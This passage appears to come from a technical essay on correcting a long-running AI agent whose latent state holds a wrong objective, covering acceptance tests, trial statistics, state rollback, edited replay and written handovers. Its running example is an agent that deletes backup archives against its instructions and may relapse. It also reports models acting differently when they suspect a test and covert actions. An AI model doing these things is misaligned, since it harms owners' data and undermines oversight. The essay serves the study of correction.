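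The migration agent's apparent task might be the wrong one, because after 18 hours of cutting storage costs, most of its transcript would support the old aim. An edited agent that left an old archive in place might mistake this for a lapse and go back to deleting archives, especially if its instructions told it to stay on task. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a helpful intervention from a hostile one. However, they steered models towards irrelevant topics and did not test resistance to a new objective that made sense in context. An owner could reduce the risk by editing the transcript along with the state so that the two agree.

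Once a model has gone back, it also tends to stay there. After a restart, the steered replies scored 54.5 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for replies that began with a relevant passage of the same length but had no restart, and 8.7 for replies with neither. A relapse could similarly grow stronger as new actions in support of the old aim accumulate in the agent's transcript.

### An acceptance test for the migration agent

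Because a program can copy latent state exactly, the owner can test an edit before relying on it. A reasonable test for the migration agent would go like this:

1. Branch the run. Save the latent state at hour 30, along with the agent's files and transcript, and start several copies from it. Edit some and leave the others as they are. Connect all of them to simulated storage, so that no copy can delete a real backup.
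2. Probe for the old aim. Fill a disk, send a high storage bill, or offer a cheaper plan with fewer archives. An edited copy should protect the backups and keep migrating data.
3. Check the migration record. Ask which tables the agent has moved, and compare its answers with the new system. Then give it the customer table with two date formats and see whether it handles both.
4. Continue for many steps, repeating the second and third steps at intervals.
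5. If the edited copies pass, put a fresh copy of the edited state to work. The copies from the test have the bills and full disks in their state, which could influence what they do next.

The steps cover the four tests of selective correction, but they are informative only if the unedited copies fail. If a full disk leads an unedited copy to delete backups in only 10 per cent of trials, an edit that did nothing would still have a 12 per cent chance of producing 20 trials without a deletion. The owner should look for situations in which the unedited agent almost always deletes something.

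The situations also need to look real, because suspecting a test can change an agent's behaviour. In a trial of destructive actions during programming, Anthropic found signs in the explanations that Claude suspected a test in 16 per cent of cases, though it never wrote this down. The figure was below 1 per cent in real conversations. The Decoder describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, in which removing a model's remarks about being tested from its reasoning increased the rate of covert actions, while adding such remarks reduced it. A branch helps because its history is genuine up to hour 30. A disk warning in the usual format would be less likely to reveal the test than a message asking whether the agent still wants to cut costs.

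### How many clean trials are enough?

If an edited agent relapses with probability p in each trial, the chance of no relapse in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with n clean trials at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A run of 100 trials without a relapse is still consistent with a relapse rate of up to 2.95 per cent, and a single relapse would raise that limit to about 4.7 per cent.

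Suppose each trial puts the agent in front of a full disk and lasts 15 minutes, which costs $25. If the agent will meet five full disks in the last ten hours of the migration, the limits are:

| Clean trials | Highest relapse rate per full disk | Highest chance of a relapse over five | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% | $250 |
| 20 | 14% | 53% | $500 |
| 100 | 3% | 14% | $2,500 |
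| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | $25,000 |

An operator needs about 100 clean trials to be confident that the chance of harm is below 15 per cent, the level at which a $3,000 reset becomes worthwhile. Those trials, the $50 edit and $500 for 20 trials of the unedited agent cost $3,050 in total, slightly more than a reset. The earlier case for trying an edit first depended on an immediate, free check, which these trials don't provide. Testing would make more sense for an agent with 300 hours of progress to lose, or if the owner could run each trial in a minute or two.

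The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred steps of one run don't count as a hundred trials, because a relapse at one step makes another more likely. A hundred copies that start from the same state with all random choices switched off don't count either, since they should all do the same thing. The limit applies only to situations like those in the trials.

Short trials can't reveal a relapse that takes hours to develop. Running one branch for the remaining ten hours would cost $1,000, so running three would cost as much as a reset, and even three clean runs wouldn't rule out a relapse rate of up to 63 per cent. A cheaper option is to run one branch to the end, save its state every hour, and start short trials from each saved state. These trials could catch a slow return to the old aim in that branch, but because they all share one history, they would provide little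 evidence of how often other branches would relapse.

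## What can be done between a full reset and a direct edit?

A direct edit requires the owner to find the objective among the numbers in the latent state, and testing the edit can take as much work as a full reset. Other options require less knowledge of those numbers. The owner can return to an earlier state, rebuild the state from an edited record, or have the agent write down its progress and start again from that note. Two more options must be built into the agent from the start. One keeps the objective out of the latent state, and the other divides latent memory into units that someone can delete one at a time.

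### Returning to a saved state

If a program saved the migration agent's latent state just before hour 12, the owner can load that copy, give the agent the right objective and let it continue. This loses the 18 hours of work done since then, worth $1,800, whereas a full reset loses all 30 hours, worth $3,000. At the lower cost, correcting the agent is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 9 per cent.

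A program can cut a KV cache back to hour 12 by dropping the later entries, but as *HiState* (2026) explains, a recurrent state offers no such place to cut, so the owner needs a saved copy. In Mamba-2, undoing one token means subtracting what it wrote and dividing by the decay factor:

Sₜ₋₁ = (Sₜ − vₜkₜᵀ) / αₜ

Reversing the updates requires the value, key and decay factor of every token, and each division by the decay factor α enlarges any rounding error. At α = 0.99, going back 500 tokens enlarges it about 150 times. In DeltaNet, a full-strength write is irreversible because it erases whatever the key held before. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by keeping an older copy of the state and the inputs of the latest tokens, so those tokens can be undone by moving a pointer. Its buffer covers 16 tokens, which is enough to discard a few wrongly guessed words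 but not to go back 18 hours.

Saved copies are small enough to keep. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) measured the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that mixes recurrent and attention layers, at about 50 megabytes, and that of the 27-billion-parameter version at about 150. Forty hourly copies of the larger model's state would take up 6 gigabytes, plus one KV cache. But saving that state at every token would take about 150 terabytes for a million tokens.

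Correcting an objective requires older copies of the agent's state, but an owner shouldn't rely on the copies that a serving system makes for speed. The next message in a conversation requires only the newest state, so Wang and Wang's system discards older copies early once a newer one exists on the same path.

Choosing the right hour is harder than loading the copy, because the agent may have taken on its aim well before it first deleted anything. With hourly copies, the owner could run a binary search. They would start a few agents from the hour 15 copy in simulated storage, fill a disk, and see whether the agents delete backups, then move to an earlier or later copy depending on the result. Five rounds would cover 30 hours. With three $25 trials per round, the search costs $375, which is reasonable if agents with the aim almost always delete something. If each round needs 20 trials, the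 search costs $2,500, more than the $1,200 saved by going back to hour 12 instead of doing a full reset.

The restored agent also has no record of the tables it moved after hour 12, although they are already in the new system, so it may move them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes how restored agents send slightly different requests the second time, which outside services treat as new, so a payment or a deletion can happen twice. The program can prevent this by recording the results of past actions and giving them to the agent instead of letting it act again. For actions that cannot be directly undone, the survey recommends compensation, a further action that makes up for the first. Only 27 of the 435 works that the survey classified had any rollback mechanism.

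Finally, the bill that prompted the aim at hour 12 may still be in the agent's inbox. The owner should remove it or tell the agent what to do about it.

### Replaying an edited record

Replacing the old objective in the saved inputs and replaying them can preserve work done after hour 12. The program can start from a state saved before the first changed input and recompute only what follows. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) describes the same approach for ordinary serving, in which the system saves a few states and recomputes the gaps between them.

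This is fast because the model only has to read, without waiting for tools or producing new text. Wang and Wang measured about 0.2 milliseconds per token for the 27-billion-parameter model on one data-centre processor. At that rate, a million tokens would take less than four minutes, but a real transcript of that length would take longer because attention slows as the text grows.

Wang and Wang also describe a kind of replay that needs 6 to 37 times less computation per token, but it wouldn't help with a correction. It logs the inputs to the recurrent layers and repeats only the state updates, skipping the rest of the model. This reproduces the state bit for bit. The logged inputs are the keys, values and decay factors that the model computed while pursuing the old objective, so repeating them would restore that objective too. An edited record has to go through every layer again. Approximate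 methods are no better suited. One of them, SuffixReplay, rebuilds the state from the last few hundred tokens, and in Wang and Wang's tests its accuracy fell by 13 to 17 per cent on texts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Replay requires the complete inputs, including every tool output, and the same version of the model. A text log has gaps because it can't record latent thoughts. Even a perfect record describes what the agent did under the old aim. Suppose the record is edited to begin with "keep every backup". It still shows the agent deleting archives 4 to 9 at hour 20, and a disk report at hour 21 shows the space this freed. The model then reads a history in which it acted against its instructions.

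Menon and colleagues in effect ran this kind of replay on text agents when they changed the goal in the system prompt and kept the trades. Two of their models carried on with the old goal. The agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely, which is encouraging for an owner. If the migration agent behaved the same way, a few trials straight afterwards would probably show whether the replay had worked.

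If the owner also removes the deletions from the record, they should replace them with a plain statement such as "an earlier run deleted archives 4 to 9 by mistake", because otherwise the disk report makes no sense. But each further cut risks losing some progress. For example, if the agent noticed the two date formats while looking for archives to delete, cutting that part of the record could remove the finding.

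It is also difficult to confirm that an edited replay produced the right state, because there is no earlier copy of that state to compare it with. A restored copy is easier to check, since a program can compare it with the saved one number by number. Even then, comparing only the outputs is not enough. *Validating Hybrid-State Cache Recovery for GLM-5.3-Flash with vLLM and LMCache* (2026) warns that two runs can produce the same tokens without having the same internal state.

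### Handing over in writing

The owner can also ask the agent to write down its progress as text, then clear the latent state and start a new run from that note with the new objective. The agent decodes its own state, so nobody else has to interpret the numbers. Everything carried over to the new run is in the note, which the owner can read, correct and check against the new system.

Compaction, which agent programs use when a conversation gets too long, already works similarly. *RECAP* (2026) gives a prompt for "a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the original task". The summary should cover progress, key decisions, constraints, observations, next steps and any data the next agent needs. The program then puts the original task prompt, this summary and the agent's last action into a fresh context.

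A correction would need a different version. The owner would replace the task prompt and leave out the last action, which might be a deletion. The owner would also drop the request for decisions and next steps, because the agent would list "clear archive disks 4 to 9" there. It would be safer to ask only which tables the agent has moved, how it checked them and what it has learned about the data.

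The note can still leave things out, and research on compaction gives some idea of how much. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51.

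They also examined 269 instructions that real users had given to coding agents. The summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 per cent of those about what not to do or touch. "Keep every backup" is an instruction of the second kind, so the owner should write it into the new task prompt rather than rely on the note.

A summary can create a wrong objective. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The summary omitted this condition and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

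Losses of this kind are hard to notice. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 unusual project constraints in a long conversation, such as a retry limit of 7 where 3 would be normal. After three rounds of summarising, 46 per cent survived, and the model used ordinary defaults in place of the rest without mentioning that anything was missing. A single handover should lose less.

These figures all concern instructions, and progress may fare better or worse. Salle and colleagues found that the scores of the two newer models hardly depended on how often compaction occurred, and they attribute this to files on disk that the agents could reread. Progress that exists only in latent state has no such backup. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that when a summary replaced their history, agents became worse at recognising that they had finished a task.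 The migration agent might similarly go back to tables it had already checked.

An owner who distrusts the agent might want another model to write the note, but that model could read only the transcript and might write a worse summary. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries for GPT-5.4, the average score on one benchmark fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

If the note covered four-fifths of the migration agent's record, the new run would have to redo $600 of work. The owner could reduce this cost by keeping the old latent state on disk. Whenever the new run reached a gap in the note, the owner could load a copy of the old agent without tool access and ask it about what was missing.

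### Keeping the objective out of latent state

The owner would have less to undo if the latent state had never held the objective. The program can instead show the model a written objective at every step and use the latent state only to track progress. The owner then corrects the agent by changing one line of text.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent a model from storing its written objective in its latent state. Each time the model rereads the objective, its recurrent layers can copy it into the state again. Training can also reward the model for keeping this copy, because the state has a fixed size and the objective determines what is worth remembering. If the objective stays the same throughout each training run, the copy stays correct, so a model that relies on it performs as well as one that rereads the text. Changing the written objective partway through some training runs might discourage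 the model from relying on the copy, because following it would then mean failing the task.

The value of storing the objective in the state also depends on how the model uses that state. Storing it is useful for choosing actions, because the best action depends on the objective, but much less useful if the state is used only to predict an action's effects. For example, deleting archive 7 frees the same amount of disk space whatever the reason for deleting it.

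For agents that operate software through its screen, *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) separates goals from the "predictive state", which holds only facts about the software that come from earlier steps and affect what will happen next. Goals and reasoning belong in the agent's general memory, which the predictive state doesn't replace. An owner would therefore know to correct the goal in general memory.

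*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) goes further with a small robotics-style planner. A world model represents images of a simulated scene as vectors, which the planner uses to work out how to push an object. The goal is given as a sentence, such as "The red object is at the green zone". A separate network with 1.1 million parameters combines the sentence with the current scene to produce a goal vector, and the planner scores possible actions against it. Changing the sentence changes the goal vector but not the world model's representation of the scene. The program computes the goal vector again halfway through each 20-step episode, so a new sentence could take effect then. However, every goal in these tests was an arrangement of objects that a picture could show, unlike a goal such as "finish the migration and keep every backup".

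*Memorilla* partly separates the two because its encoder fills the store without seeing the current query. The stored vectors therefore contain the agent's objective only if the stored text does, but the migration agent's stored turns would include 18 hours of deletions.

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose putting dangerous capabilities and some kinds of planning into separate modules of a large language model. During training, examples with a given label would train the matching module, while the other modules stayed frozen or changed less. An operator could then switch off one module and leave the rest running. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that capabilities may leak between modules and that the model may become less capable. Also, because the modules would hold abilities rather than aims, switching off long-term planning might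 stop the migration agent from pursuing savings, but it would also stop it from planning the migration.

### Dividing latent memory into units

Latent memory can also be divided into separate parts, somewhat like the lines of a notes file. The model in *Memory as a cache* (2026) splits text into blocks and encodes each one independently. Deleting a block's vectors therefore leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded that block, which isn't true of deleting entries from an ordinary KV cache. The drawback is that no block can build on another during encoding, so the model has to combine them when it looks something up.

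In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on a larger scale. They stored facts in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. In one of their systems, each fact has its own unit, with a key based on the question the fact answers. When given a new question, the system gives most weight to the units whose keys are most similar to it. An operator deletes a fact by removing its unit.

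They measured how many facts from a standard forgetting benchmark the model could recall at each stage:

| | Before storing the facts | After storing them | After removing the units to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to forget | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Facts to keep | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

This is the cleanest selective deletion from a non-text memory in the studies described so far. But it removed facts from parametric memory, and an objective in a running state may be harder to remove because it may leave traces in many units, while a question about a fact needs only one. Siavoshian and colleagues add that removing a unit doesn't prove all related information is gone. In another of their systems, which stored several dated versions of some facts, deletion changed accuracy on the remaining versions by up to 4.4 percentage points.

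Separate units also held more facts. With a fixed amount of training, a single shared adapter recalled every fact when given 20, but only 39 per cent when given 150, while the separate units recalled all 150. Each unit took up about 220 kilobytes, so 10,000 would need roughly 2 gigabytes.

Replacing a fact was much harder than deleting one. Siavoshian and colleagues tested 62 pairs of questions about facts that had changed. Each pair had one question set before the change and one set after it, and counted as right only if both answers were right. Two kinds of shared adapter got no pairs right. The same base model got 59 right with the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 with four retrieved records. An owner whose agent has this sort of memory would do better to delete the unit that holds the old objective and write the new objective as text.

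The owner would also have to find the units that the agent derived from the old objective, such as "archive 7 can go". *Always-On Agents* recommends that every record list its sources and that every action link to the records that justified it. A program could then trace everything that followed from "reduce storage costs". Otherwise, the owner would have to review every unit written since hour 12.

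### Comparing the options

For the migration agent, the five options compare as follows:

| Option | Progress kept | Old objective left behind | Ease of confirmation | Cost | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a saved state | Everything before hour 12 | None if the copy is early enough, but the agent may form it again | Easy to check the copy, harder to check the hour | $1,800 of lost work, plus any search for the right hour | A copy from before the objective entered |
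| Replay an edited record | Potentially most of it | Traces in the record of what the agent did | The record is readable, but the new state isn't | Minutes of computing, plus the editing | Complete inputs and the same model |
| Written handover, then reset | What the note contains | Only what the note repeats | Easiest, because the owner can read everything carried over | $600 if the note misses a fifth | An agent that can report its progress and does so honestly |
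| Objective in text only | All | Any copy in the latent state | Hard without testing behaviour | One edited line | A design that keeps the objective out of the state |
| Separate latent units | All units not deleted | Anything the agent derived from it | Easy for the deleted unit, hard for what came from it | One deletion, plus a search for related units | Units that the model encodes independently |

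The owner could also combine the first three options. At hour 30, the owner would have the agent write a note, then check it. The owner would then load the copy from just before hour 12 and give it the new objective and the part of the note that covers the later hours. The agent would keep its latent record of the first 12 hours and depend on the note only for the remaining 18. If the note covered four-fifths of those, the agent would lose $360 of work. The corrected agent should still go through the acceptance test, since the note or the bill in the inbox could bring the old aim back.

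### What the design advice would cost

A long-running agent is easier to correct if its developer keeps the objective and any prohibitions in text, saves the latent state regularly along with the complete inputs, and stores latent memories in separate units where possible. The main objection is that latent memory makes agents faster and sometimes better, and restricting it could reduce that advantage.

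*Memorilla* shows the benefits at stake. Besides improving performance in text adventures, it answered questions about 512 documents in 0.74 seconds, compared with 19.9 seconds for a model that read all the text. When checking claims against a knowledge base, it was right 84.33 per cent of the time, compared with 80.43 per cent with the full text, and used 108 times fewer tokens to represent the documents.

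These savings come from compressing long material, but an objective is short. If it takes 30 tokens, reading it at each of 1,000 steps adds 30,000 tokens in total, so keeping it in text slows the run very little. The same argument applies to anything short that may change. In Siavoshian and colleagues' test of changed facts, prompts with retrieved records averaged 144 tokens and produced 62 correct pairs, while the adapters' prompts averaged 5 tokens and produced none.

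Latent memory is also weaker on exact details. *Memorilla* did better than text retrieval on "why" and "how" questions about long stories, but worse on "who" and "which" questions. A list of migrated tables consists of exact names, so it would be better kept in a file, where it would also survive a reset.

Separate units have a bigger drawback, because a model that can't connect its memories as it forms them may miss connections that a single state would have made. Keeping objectives in text could also weaken planning, if agents turn out to plan much better in latent thoughts than in words. A plan contains its aim, so a developer who wanted the better planning might have to accept an objective in the latent state. The owner would then depend on saved states and complete records, and the program has to start keeping both before the objective goes wrong. An owner who has neither at hour 30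 can still ask the agent for a note.
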